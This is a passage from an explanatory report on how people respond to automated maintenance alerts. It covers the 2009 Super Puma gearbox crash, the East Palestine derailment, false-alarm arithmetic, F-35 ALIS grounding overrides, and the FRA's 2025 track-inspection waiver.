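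Some professions already require recent practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep an active licence, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A maintenance equivalent could require a certain number of unaided diagnoses per quarter, followed by a test. Counting hours worked would be a poor substitute, because a mechanic can spend a whole shift resetting computers without diagnosing a fault.

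Companies may not pay for such practice unless somebody requires it. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that balances the cost of practice against the cost of errors. With the best automated checker, the simulated organisation gave up routine practice altogether. It found 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but its staff found only 21.5% when the checker first failed. These figures come from a model, but the incentive is realistic because a better tool makes it harder to justify time spent working without it.

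The records of Flight 8501 would make a good paper exercise. Trainees could receive the post-flight reports, log entries and passed tests in the order the mechanics saw them, and decide at each point whether they would close the job. They should also say whom they would call for a new limiter, and what they would tell the captain when he asks whether he can do the reset himself.

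## Warnings that people did not act on: a North Sea helicopter and the East Palestine train

The mechanics who maintained Flight 8501's aircraft at least responded to its fault messages with resets and tests. Condition monitoring should give people more time to act, because it can raise an alert while a damaged part is still working. In the two accidents below, monitoring equipment detected signs of a real fault, but the helicopter and the train stayed in service. Both monitoring systems compared readings with fixed limits and did not use machine learning.

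### One metal chip in a gearbox

On 1 April 2009 a Eurocopter AS332 L2 Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, was flying 14 passengers from an oil platform in the North Sea to Aberdeen. Seconds after the co-pilot radioed that the helicopter was serviceable, the main gearbox broke apart. The main rotor came off about 20 seconds later, and all 16 people aboard died. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) traces the failure to a fatigue crack in one gear.

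The gearbox reduces the engines' speed of 23,000 revolutions per minute to about 265 at the rotor. The last stage uses eight "planet" gears, which circle a central gear. Each planet gear is also the outer ring of its own bearing, so steel rollers run around its inner surface. This surface can wear by flaking, which usually releases many small particles into the oil over a long period. Eurocopter relied mainly on catching those particles to detect damage to the planet gears.

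A magnetic chip detector has a plug that attracts steel particles. A particle at least 2.28 mm long can bridge two contacts on the plug and complete an electrical circuit. If the circuit stays closed for 15 seconds, the system records a warning. The detector next to G-REDL's planet gears sent its warnings to a memory card, not to the cockpit. Mechanics downloaded the card at the base, usually once a day, and also inspected the plug every 25 flying hours.

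The helicopter also monitored vibration, as Britain had required since 1999 for passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. Eighteen sensors measured vibration around the engines, gearboxes and shafts, and an onboard computer turned the measurements into numbers called condition indicators. A program on the ground then compared some of these with thresholds. An amber alert meant staff should look at related indicators, and a red one meant they should investigate the component immediately.

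The first chip warning came on the afternoon of 24 March, eight days before the crash. By the end of the day the system had recorded 667 warnings, probably because one particle was only just long enough to bridge the contacts and kept making and breaking the circuit. Nobody saw them. The memory card had not closed down properly, perhaps because it was full, so the ground program showed no alerts, although the data could still be found by searching the menus.

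The next morning an engineer at the operator, Bond Offshore Helicopters, saw an alert, but G-REDL had already left on another flight. When it came back, Bond withdrew it from that day's flights. A first inspection of the plugs found nothing. The second download showed 94 more warnings, so the engineer removed the plug again and found a single particle measuring 2.88 by 0.8 mm.

He did not think this unusual. Bond had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, and the same job had left particles in other helicopters' gearboxes, as other operators and Eurocopter later confirmed. His explanation took account of the context and was based on a true fact, but it was wrong. Bond still planned to replace the gearbox with one from another helicopter.

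### How the warning lost its meaning

The maintenance manual had a procedure for a particle found on this plug. Engineers had to open the section containing the planet gears and collect any particles from a ring of magnets underneath. Bond's engineers did not consult this procedure. They had also noticed an abnormal vibration trend on a different gear and telephoned Eurocopter's monitoring specialists about it.

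Bond's engineer said he told the specialist about the particle on the planet-gear detector. The specialist understood that the particles had come from the main section of the gearbox, below the planet gears, and passed this on verbally to a colleague who knew the gearbox. Eurocopter had a standard form for these enquiries, with spaces for the warnings and the maintenance details. Bond had used it for another helicopter that day, but not for G-REDL.

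Eurocopter replied by email, telling the engineers to follow a general guide to identifying particles. If the particles covered less than 50 mm² and a check of a nut on the rotor brake found nothing abnormal, "there is no need to ground the aircraft". The particle covered about 2.3 mm², less than 5% of the limit.

The guide described the types of particle but had no photographs. The engineers decided that their particle was silver or cadmium plating, which the guide listed as unimportant. They drained and filtered the oil, found nothing else and cancelled the gearbox replacement. As a precaution, Bond still had the detectors inspected between flights, which found no more particles. The gear failed 36 flying hours after the engineer had found the particle, which a laboratory later identified as steel from that gear.

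Identifying the steel correctly might not have saved the helicopter. For a small quantity of steel, the guide allowed the gearbox to stay in service with close monitoring for 25 flying hours, and Bond took similar precautions. Opening the planet-gear section might have revealed more, but nobody can know what was on the magnets because the break-up destroyed most of the plate that held them.

The limit of 50 mm² suited the slow flaking that Eurocopter expected, which sheds a lot of metal. After the accident, the company told operators that a fatigue crack grows faster and releases only a few particles. A small amount of debris could therefore indicate a much more urgent fault, but the guide that the engineers used did not include this warning.

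Bond was right to plan to replace the gearbox. It leased its gearboxes from Eurocopter for a fixed charge per flying hour, so replacing one early would have taken time but would not have added to that charge. The engineers dropped the plan after expert advice based on a misunderstanding about where the particle came from. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, since the tool was right and people found a harmless explanation for its warning. The vibration trend that had prompted the telephone call turned out to be an error in the ground software.

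### What the vibration data could not show

The vibration system gave no warning of the failure. One sensor covered all the planet gears in the gearbox, and bearings produce a faint, high-frequency vibration that fades with distance. The program had thresholds for some gear indicators but none for bearings. It also used the wrong rotation speeds to search for patterns typical of a damaged bearing in this part of the gearbox, so the resulting bearing indicators were invalid.

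After the crash, Eurocopter's design office analysed the raw data with newer methods. It found two indicators that had risen in the final weeks, but not enough to trigger even an amber alert on the company's latest system. Its specialists said they would not have recommended any maintenance. Up to August 2010, Eurocopter had found no change in vibration in any case of flaking on the outer bearing surface of a planet gear in this type of helicopter, so normal vibration readings were not a reason to dismiss the particle.

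Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had already commissioned research into a better way to analyse vibration. GE Aviation developed a method called Advanced Anomaly Detection and tested it between 2004 and 2009, mostly before the accident. The program uses machine learning to build a model of normal vibration from the records of many healthy gearboxes, then measures how far new data differ from it. It could flag two indicators that each stayed below their own threshold but moved in a combination that no healthy gearbox had produced.

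In two trials on helicopters in service, GE found that the machine-learning method revealed both helicopter problems and faulty instruments better than the existing analysis did. Jarvis and Sleight do not give its detection rate or the number of false alarms. The AAIB then had GE apply the method to G-REDL's data, and it found nothing unusual. The readings for the failed gear's stage were well within the normal fleet's range because the sensor had not picked up the damage.

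This component was difficult to monitor. Vibration monitoring works better on other parts and has proved effective on the bearings of the tail rotor's drive shaft, which are close to the sensors. The AAIB had promoted condition monitoring in earlier recommendations because it thought monitoring could have prevented some accidents. An industry group formed after the G-REDL crash endorsed GE's method and asked for it to be introduced on helicopters serving Britain's oil and gas industry.

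Laboratory analysis of the oil could have provided more evidence, since it detects particles too small for the magnetic plug. Eurocopter's predecessor had stopped supporting such analysis in 1986, arguing that the conventional methods were safe enough and that careless use of oil analysis had caused unjustified gearbox removals. The AAIB recommended that Eurocopter add another method, such as analysis of debris in the oil.

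After the accident, European regulators required operators to remove the ring of magnets, which had kept particles away from the detector in the main section. Eurocopter also issued a new identification guide with colour pictures. Two years later, Bond's inspections caught a damaged planet gear on another Super Puma, G-REDN. Staff found several small particles in March 2011 and monitored the gearbox closely for 25 flying hours without finding any more. They then returned to routine inspections and found three more particles 87 flying hours after the first discovery. The electrical detector had registered none of these, but Bond removed the gearbox. Its planet gear had five areas of flaking.

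The improvements did not prevent another accident of this kind. In 2016 an EC225, a closely related helicopter, crashed near Bergen in Norway, killing all 13 people aboard. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, Norwegian investigators traced this crash, too, to the failure of a second-stage planet gear.

### A hot bearing on the way to East Palestine

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated on its 23rd car. WHYY's *Here’s the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* reports that 38 cars derailed and that 11 of them carried toxic chemicals. In the following days, Norfolk Southern had the vinyl chloride in five tank cars vented and burned. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, later called this unnecessary.

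Railroads place hot bearing detectors beside the line to measure the temperature of each bearing as a train passes. Unlike automated track inspection, they look for damage to the train and not to the rails. The train passed three of them in 30 miles:

| Detector | Reading above air temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38°F | No alert |
| Salem, about 11 miles later | 103°F | Non-critical alert to a remote desk |
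| East Palestine | 253°F | Critical alarm to the crew |

Norfolk Southern's policy did not call for the crew to stop and inspect the train until a hot bearing reached at least 115 degrees, according to Good Morning America. Stephens (2023) reports in *Hot box warning came too late for Norfolk Southern train that derailed* that no reading reached the critical threshold until moments before the derailment. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* states that the crew had no hot-bearing warning before the last detector.

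The Salem detector's reading of 103 degrees above the surrounding air was also wrong. Fortune (2024) reports that surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed through Salem. An NTSB investigator, quoted in Salem News' *NTSB draft report concludes hot wheel bearing caused derailment, vent-and-burn unnecessary* (2024), pointed out that a fire is hotter than that, so the detector should in theory have raised a critical alarm.

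The alert went to a desk for monitoring the detectors on Norfolk Southern's entire network. One analyst was on duty that night, working from home. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), he had no formal breaks for lunch or the bathroom and did not see the Salem alert. Good Morning America instead reports that he judged the alert non-critical, but the NTSB investigator said it had already reached the desk as a non-critical alarm.

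The difference hardly matters, because Norfolk Southern's rules required no action after a single elevated reading. The company had an analyst in the loop, but he could have added protection that night only by going beyond the rules, and he had little reason to do so. Somebody standing beside the track at Salem could have seen the flames, but the analyst was responsible for the whole network and worked from alerts based on the detectors' readings.

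Waiting for a second high reading is a common-sense way to avoid stopping trains because of a faulty sensor. But the next detector was about 19 miles away, or 28 minutes at 40 miles an hour, and the second reading came too late to prevent the derailment.

A rule based on the trend could have raised the alarm earlier. The reading rose by 65 degrees in the 11 miles before Salem, or 5.9 degrees a mile. If it continued to rise at that rate, the next detector would show:

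103 + 19 × 5.9 = 215°F

That is far above the stopping limit, even though the estimate uses the falsely low reading at Salem. However, such a rule is easy to choose in hindsight, and it would also stop some trains whose bearings were warming up for harmless reasons.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) found that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident. By June 2024 Norfolk Southern had two people on duty and was aiming for three. A second analyst makes it more likely that someone will see an alert, but would not have helped at Salem without a change to the rule about single readings.

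### Detector rules after the derailment

Federal law did not require or regulate these detectors when the NTSB presented its findings in June 2024. Railroads installed them voluntarily and set different alarm temperatures (Roll Call, 2024). The NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to set standards for the detectors and rules for how railroads respond to their warnings.

By 2026 Congress was considering rail safety legislation. FreightWaves reports that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved a transport bill that includes the Railway Safety Act, with requirements for better trackside detection, stronger inspections and two-person crews. President Trump had endorsed the act that week. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

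The Association of American Railroads opposed it. Its president said that many provisions had no proven safety benefit and that 2025 had been the industry's safest year on several measures, with record lows in derailments and equipment-caused accidents. These figures suggest that railroads can improve without new mandates, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from detectors. They also do not resolve the NTSB's narrower complaint that each company could set its own bearing temperature at which a train must stop.

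At Aberdeen, the people who received the warning had the authority and the time to ground the helicopter, and they at first intended to replace its gearbox. Clear photographs of the particles, or a written enquiry to Eurocopter, might have changed the outcome. Similar improvements would not have helped the Norfolk Southern analyst, who needed a more accurate sensor and a different rule from his employer, which had decided in advance that such an alert did not justify stopping a train.

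### Why most alerts can be false

The people who set Norfolk Southern's thresholds and the engineer who explained away the particle both had to allow for false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system checks 10,000 flights, and a real fault is present on 10 of them. The system detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of flights without a fault:

Real faults detected: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = about 100

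Share of alerts that are real: 9 / 109 = 8%

A system that is right 99% of the time on healthy aircraft therefore produces about 11 false alarms for every real one, because healthy aircraft are so much more common. A mechanic who handles one alert a month would find a real fault only about once a year. The chance that ten alerts in a row are all false is:

0.917¹⁰ = 0.42

After such a run of false alerts, a mechanic could reasonably expect the next one to be false too. If 92% of alerts are false, a mechanic who doubts each one has understood the tool correctly and is not being complacent.

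The mechanic still has good reason to act on the alert, because it raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. If a check reliably finds the fault, checking every alert is worthwhile as long as missing a fault is worse than doing about 12 checks. That is clearly true for a part whose failure can bring down a helicopter, but it may not be for a reading light. A company that demands the same response to both will waste time and teach its staff to take alerts less seriously.

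Repeated warnings are not always additional evidence of a fault. G-REDL's system recorded 837 chip warnings in two days, but if the same particle caused them all, they were one piece of evidence. A finding from a separate method, such as laboratory analysis of the oil, would have added more evidence.

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more faults. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other two use invented rates to show the effect of moving the threshold. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed review time of ten minutes per alert.

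| Threshold | Faults detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Faults missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: 60% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 6 | 10 | 38% | 4 | 3 hours |
| Medium: 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% | 1 | 18 hours |
| Low: 99% detection, 5% false alarms | 9.9 | 500 | 2% | 0.1 | 85 hours |

Staff would probably trust the high threshold most because more than a third of its alerts are real, but it misses four times as many faults as the medium one. The low threshold misses almost nothing but needs nearly five times as many hours of review as the medium one. If the company does not provide those hours, people will skip alerts and the extra detection will be lost. The number of people reviewing alerts therefore limits how sensitive the alarms can usefully be. A company with a single analyst covering a whole railroad has a strong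 reason to keep its thresholds high.

Maintenance companies were still struggling with this choice in 2026. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* says they are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. To do this well, a company has to know how many of its alerts were real, so someone has to examine the parts it removes and report what they find.

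Helicopter operators often lacked this feedback. During the CAA's trials, GE could not obtain a single workshop report on gearboxes that operators had removed because of unusual vibration or metal particles. GE said this was seriously holding back work on better analysis. Without such reports, an engineer cannot learn from experience which alerts to take seriously. Prompt feedback was one of Kahneman and Klein's two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition.

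Eurocopter did not routinely send flaking planet gears to its laboratory, because it assumed that this damage could not endanger the helicopter. When the laboratory did examine a gear that had come out of service in 2005, it reported no unusual type of failure, but photographs of the sectioned gear showed cracks running through the hardened surface into the metal below. Jarvis and Sleight write that if the laboratory had identified this cracking, Eurocopter might have been able to take precautions almost four years before G-REDL crashed.

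## The F-35's logistics software and the decision to override it

American squadrons flying the F-35, a fighter built by Lockheed Martin, had far more alerts than they could easily investigate. Their logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), often signalled that an aircraft should stay on the ground because a parts record was missing or wrong, but commanders sometimes let it fly anyway.

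The fullest account of this is *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO staff visited five of the ten American F-35 bases. Much of the evidence comes from what pilots, mechanics and supply staff told them, because the Pentagon had never set a standard for measuring how well ALIS worked.

### Parts records and the rule for flight

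ALIS combined more than 65 applications for tasks such as ordering parts, tracking repairs and planning missions. After a flight, staff transferred the aircraft's maintenance data from a portable memory device to a server at the squadron. Mechanics used rugged laptops to look up instructions and record their work. The data also went to a central computer that Lockheed Martin owned.

Certain parts had an electronic record that gave their history and the number of hours left before mechanics had to replace them. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft was ready to fly only when ALIS held all the records for its installed parts. This is a fixed rule and needs no machine learning. A missing record could ground an aircraft like this:

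1. A spare part arrives without its electronic record, or with a corrupt one.
2. A mechanic installs the part correctly.
3. ALIS finds no valid record for the part, so it treats the aircraft as incomplete and signals that it should not fly.
4. The squadron asks Lockheed Martin to supply or correct the record.
5. Until the record arrives, the aircraft stays on the ground unless someone with authority decides to fly it.

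A rule that demands every record is very sensitive to small gaps. Suppose an aircraft has 500 parts with records, a figure invented for this example, and each record is sound 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the aircraft is complete is:

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61

Almost four in ten aircraft would therefore get a signal to stay on the ground, even if every part was in perfect condition. If only 99% of the records were sound, fewer than one aircraft in 100 would pass.

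The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of the 263 spare parts (81%) delivered to one base in June 2018 had no electronic record, according to GAO. Users at all five bases told GAO that ALIS often signalled that an aircraft should be grounded when mechanics knew that the parts were correctly installed and safe. Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* reports that Robert Behler, then the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, also found that bad data was grounding usable aircraft.

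Whether mechanics can really know that a part is safe depends on which fact is missing. These are illustrations, not cases from GAO:

| Problem with the record | What the squadron can check | Grounds for flying anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A new part has no record | Serial number and delivery papers | Good, if the papers show that the part is new |
| The record has the wrong serial number | The plate on the part | Good, once someone has confirmed the right number |
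| A used part's flying hours are missing | The part's condition, and any separate log of its hours | Weak without the separate log |

A mechanic can see that a pump is properly fitted, but not how many hours of life it has left. In the first two rows of the table, the override is a context-aware judgement because the squadron has a fact that is missing from ALIS. In the last row, the squadron may have no more information than ALIS contains.

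### Workarounds and permission to fly

Users at all five bases kept their own records of information that ALIS should have captured, such as inspection deadlines, because they did not always trust its data. Users at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, the work of two and a half to five full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. One Air Force base had 20 people working full time as "ALIS Expeditors", who tracked problems with the system and pressed Lockheed Martin to solve them.

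Lockheed Martin sometimes took months to answer requests. Squadrons could not search one another's requests, so they might wait for an answer the company had already given another squadron. The Pentagon also paid a fee for each request.

Staff at several bases gave GAO figures for the time aircraft spent on the ground. GAO does not name the bases, so some of these figures may come from the same one:

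| What the base counted | Period | Hours grounded | Share of possible flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved requests about ALIS, mainly over parts records | October 2018 to September 2019 | 9,262 | 9% |
| Waiting for answers to requests about parts | Six months | 2,200 | Not given |
| Problems with ALIS, such as faulty records | October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 | 2% |
| Problems with ALIS | Fiscal year 2018 | 3,246 | 0.5% |

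A base with poor records could still report a low figure. Officials who supplied the last two figures said those figures left out some of the effects of ALIS. At the base with 16,221 hours, for example, commanders sometimes flew aircraft that ALIS had signalled should be grounded, which would reduce the number of grounded hours the base reported.

Squadron leaders, including those designated by the maintenance commander, could let aircraft fly despite missing or inaccurate records. Practice varied by base and type of part. At one base, users reported 0 to 400 electronic record problems a week during six months of 2019. They said their leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 missing or inaccurate records. One commander told GAO that he generally required mechanics to resolve such problems before a flight, but that in wartime his squadron would fly anyway and accept the risk.

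The people who accepted the risk could not correct the data themselves. Mechanics could tell them about the part's condition, but the squadron depended on Lockheed Martin to fix the record.

### Whether the overrides preserved judgement

There is a good case that they did. Commanders could keep a clerical error from grounding a sound aircraft, and mechanics could use their knowledge of the part to influence the decision. The variation between types of part suggests that at least some leaders considered what they were approving. The commander who distinguished between peace and war was also considering how much the mission mattered, which ALIS could not take into account.

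The same overrides could have taught people to discount the system. Users told GAO that squadrons that kept ignoring alerts caused by bad data might also ignore one about a real problem. One person handling 400 faulty records in a 40-hour week would have six minutes for each. A leader who approves a flight with 20 gaps in its records might examine all 20 or accept them as normal, and GAO does not report which usually happened.

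The spreadsheets gave squadrons a second source for some facts, but users warned that staff could overlook a critical item when tracking it by hand, much as Bainbridge had warned about operators' logs. If a part's flying hours were missing from both ALIS and the spreadsheet, the leader who approved the flight took responsibility for it without better information.

Distrust of ALIS extended beyond its parts records. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Representative Michael Turner, who then chaired a House panel on military aircraft, had heard from mechanics at a Florida base that ALIS had an 80% false-positive rate. The Navy's head of acquisition called false positives a "very real concern". Turner's figure is second-hand and could mean either that 80% of alerts were false or that 80% of healthy aircraft triggered an alert. If most alerts were false, some distrust was reasonable, as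 the false-alarm calculation for gearboxes showed.

The two readings may each be right about different records. Overriding the software on the basis of a part's serial number and delivery papers is good judgement. People who approve a flight because the last 20 missing records turned out to be harmless are relying on habit, which does not protect them against a part that has reached the end of its life.

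### What a record of overrides would show

GAO describes no override that proved wrong, but this is weak evidence that the overrides were sound, because the F-35 programme had no fleet-wide process for tracking how ALIS affected its aircraft. The programme classed groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems, and the two bases that tracked the effect of ALIS on readiness did not count flights made when ALIS signalled that the aircraft should not fly. A part can also fly past its limit without failing, so a bad decision may not cause an accident.

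A useful log would list each missing record, the reason for flying, the person who approved it and what the corrected record eventually showed. Suppose auditors followed up 300 such records and found that every part had been fit to fly. Statisticians use a simple rule for this situation: with 95% confidence, the true rate of unfit parts is no more than about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. That sounds low, but an aircraft may have 20 missing records. If the rate really were 1% and the cases were independent, the chance of at least one unfit part would be:

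1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

The log would show whether the overrides were right, but not whether people could still recognise a real warning. A squadron could test this with a ground exercise in which one of 20 parts with faulty records has actually reached its limit. If leaders at bases with many false signals missed it more often than leaders elsewhere, that would support the second reading. If they found it by checking each part's history, the first reading would look much stronger.

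### Faults that leave no record

Missing data can also make an aircraft look healthier than it is. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives an example in its fiscal year 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report all of them, so the reliability figures understate the problem.

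The mechanics on AirAsia's A320 faced a similar gap, because pilots often cleared the rudder limiter fault without recording it. A mechanic can question the signal produced by a missing parts record, but authority to override the system doesn't help with an unreported reset, which produces no signal. DOT&E has recommended automatic recording of such resets in every annual report since fiscal year 2022.

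### The slow move to ODIN

In January 2020, the Pentagon announced a replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). ODIN was supposed to bring a new data environment, new applications and much less work for mechanics, Host reports in *Pentagon announces replacement for F-35's ALIS*. In September 2020, a Marine Corps squadron in Arizona began flying with the support of ODIN computers, but these still ran ALIS software, according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Team Edwards helps pave way for new F-35 ODIN hardware* (2020). Inside Defense reported that by early 2022 the programme had dropped its original 2022 target for the new software and had no new date.

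The change was still under way in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order that includes work on the transition, due for completion by December 2026. The new computers run ALIS software about twice as fast and fit into two cases that together weigh about 140 pounds, while an ALIS server can weigh more than 800. They should help squadrons that deploy at short notice, but they cannot supply records that are missing when a part arrives.

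In May 2026, a Lockheed Martin engineer was still teaching ALIS to a Massachusetts unit that was about to receive its first F-35s. Harris quotes him in *Major F-35 milestone reached with 104th Fighter Wing and Lockheed Martin* as saying that mechanics would use it for "their everyday business". GAO says in one update on the 2020 recommendations that ALIS has been renamed ODIN, but in another that the Pentagon will rename it once the upgrade is complete.

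In April 2026, the Pentagon showed GAO that it now had performance targets for ODIN, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and a process for measuring the system's effect on fleet readiness. GAO had first asked for such measures in 2014. GAO's updates include no target for false grounding signals and no count of overrides, the figures that would show whether mechanics and commanders can trust the new system.

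According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that F-35s could fly and perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in fiscal year 2025. GAO describes shortages of spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion, and does not blame ALIS for the decline. Air Force officials added that the 2025 figure included new aircraft that could not yet perform missions because their software was late.

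GAO's more relevant findings are that the Pentagon and its contractors still could not fully account for the F-35's spare parts, and that many entries were missing from the official property system. This system is separate from the electronic records that ALIS checks before a flight, so the gaps do not prove that those records are still as bad as they were in 2018. But the gaps suggest that replacing the software will not be enough unless the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin also correct the data. An inventory to establish an accurate baseline was under way.

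### No equivalent authority in civil aviation

An airline manager cannot accept the risk of a missing maintenance record as an F-35 squadron leader can. A civil aircraft needs a release to service signed by an authorised person with legal duties, and neither the captain nor the chief executive can replace that signature by deciding the flight is worth the risk. Airlines can postpone some repairs, as AirAsia did when it deferred the rudder limiter fault, but only within limits set in advance.

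If an airline used software with records as unreliable as those in ALIS, it would have to establish each part's history another way, replace the part or keep the aircraft on the ground. That would cost more than an override. The expense would give the airline a strong commercial reason to get the records right, but it could also put pressure on the person who signs off the aircraft.

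## US railroads: replacing some track inspections by people

US federal rules require a qualified person to visually inspect railroad track at set intervals, a safeguard comparable to an aircraft's release to service. Freight railroads want to do these inspections less often because machines on moving trains now measure much of the same track. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let them halve the number of required inspections on busy lines.

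### What the machines measure and what people notice

Automated track inspection mainly measures geometry, the position of the two rails. FRA's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) lists five measurements:

- gauge, the distance between the rails
- cross-level, the difference in height between them
- warp, the change in cross-level along the track
- alignment, how far a rail strays sideways
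- profile, how far it strays up or down

Optical and motion sensors take the measurements, and a program compares them with fixed limits. This does not require machine learning.

Railroads have used geometry cars with their own crews since the 1970s. Newer systems need no crew and ride on a locomotive or freight car in an ordinary train, so they can measure a line as often as that train runs. (New York's subway has tried sensors on passenger trains.) The train's weight also helps, because rails on rotten ties (sleepers) may look correctly spaced until a heavy car pushes them apart.

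Human inspectors walk the line or drive along it in a hi-rail vehicle, a truck with extra wheels that fit the rails. Volpe Center's *Automated Track Inspection Infographic* (2021) points out that walkers use several senses and that drivers notice how the track feels, including any unusual bumps. Inspectors can also see rotten ties, loose fastenings, blocked drains, washed-out stone under the track and objects on the line. The railroads' trade group, the Association of American Railroads (AAR, 2025), agrees in part, saying that people are best at inspecting vegetation, turnouts (where a train can change tracks) and frogs, the castings that let a wheel cross another rail.

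Cameras could narrow the gap. AAR's president, Jefferies (2026), told a Senate subcommittee that BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, uses one system that measures geometry with lasers at every foot of track and another that uses high-speed cameras and machine learning to find defects such as broken rails. In 2023, however, FRA said that newer instruments of this kind had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspection, and that no combination of technologies could detect every defect its rules cover. The 2025 waiver depends only on geometry measurements.

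### Six test programmes and a lawsuit

FRA divides track into classes, each with its own speed limit. Inspectors must inspect class 4 and 5 track, which carries the faster freight trains, twice a week. Slower main lines need one inspection a week, or two if they carry passenger trains or more than 10 million gross tons a year. Railroads may run geometry systems as often as they like, but they need FRA's permission to reduce the number of inspections by people.

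From 2018, FRA approved test programmes at six large railroads. In each new phase of a programme, the railroad was supposed to measure geometry more often and inspect visually less often, and it had to meet safety targets before moving on. BNSF's programme had five phases and ran for 28 months, until January 2021. BNSF then moved to a waiver under which each month's rate of geometry defects determined how often it had to run its geometry-measuring machines the next month. Norfolk Southern planned three phases in 12 months and took 18, finishing in September 2021. CSX's programme lasted 32 months, but CSX never tried to go below two visual inspections a week.

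BNSF and Norfolk Southern said safety improved even as they cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month, according to Railway Supply's *Automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*. An AAR spokesman quoted in FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* said geometry defects fell by 90% in some cases. FRA's *Track Inspection Test Program* (2021) reports that no train had derailed because of track geometry on any test route.

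A large fall in geometry defects is plausible, because a railroad that finds and repairs them every few weeks will find fewer on the next run. But the programmes were designed to increase automated measurement and reduce inspectors' visits at the same time. The more frequent measurement could have produced the whole improvement, even if reducing visits made no difference or did some harm. Counts of geometry defects also don't measure the condition of ties or drains. FRA analysed the data in October 2023 and concluded that the machines had shown potential safety benefits, but it did not conclude that fewer visits were safe. Several railroads had never gone below the required number of visits.

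FreightWaves' *Railroads, union clash over use of track inspection technology* reports that BNSF asked FRA in June 2021 to extend its waiver to two more territories. FRA refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee was still studying the subject, and BNSF sued the next month. A federal court later ordered FRA to allow the expansion, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. The court noted that the waiver would let BNSF compare automated inspection with and without a reduction in the usual visits. That comparison would isolate the effect of making fewer visits.

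The advisory committee's working group met 11 times without reaching agreement, and FRA closed the task in March 2024. That October, FRA (2024) proposed requiring geometry inspections but said they were not a substitute for visual inspections. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), supported the proposal. Its president, Tony Cardwell (2025), told Congress that the railroads had opposed it, calling three or four geometry runs a year too onerous.

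### What the railroads asked for and what they got

AAR applied for an industry-wide waiver in April 2025. FRA received 34 public comments and granted part of the request on 5 December. The terms below come from the decision letter, FRA (2025).

| Subject | AAR's request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, normally twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Travelling over every main track, normally once every two weeks | Once a month | No change |
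| Geometry measurement | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Action on the worst geometry defects | Within 48 hours | Immediately on notification |
| Action on other geometry defects | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Too many geometry defects | Two months' grace before normal visits resume | Normal visits resume the next inspection week |

AAR wanted to cut visits from about 104 a year to 24, and FRA allowed 52. FRA chose weekly visits because that had been the most common frequency in the test programmes, and said it would consider further cuts after the first year. The waiver lasts five years and is open to all railroads, including commuter lines. The Long Island Rail Road has combined weekly visits with quarterly geometry runs under a waiver that dates from the 1970s.

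AAR used existing rules to argue for longer repair times. Its *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* says that on higher-speed passenger track, railroads already have two days to analyse geometry data, check a suspected defect on site and act on it. When a person finds a defect, the railroad must immediately repair it, lower the speed limit or close the track. FRA answered that BNSF had met the shorter deadlines under its own waiver and that nobody had justified longer ones.

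The deadlines start only when a trained employee has reviewed the data. FRA requires a prompt review but does not set a number of hours. The reviewer can reject a reading as an error, for example where a frog makes the gauge appear to jump. Every other reading outside the limits counts as a defect, and someone must go and measure it. People therefore still judge track geometry under the waiver, but the first person to do so now works from data.

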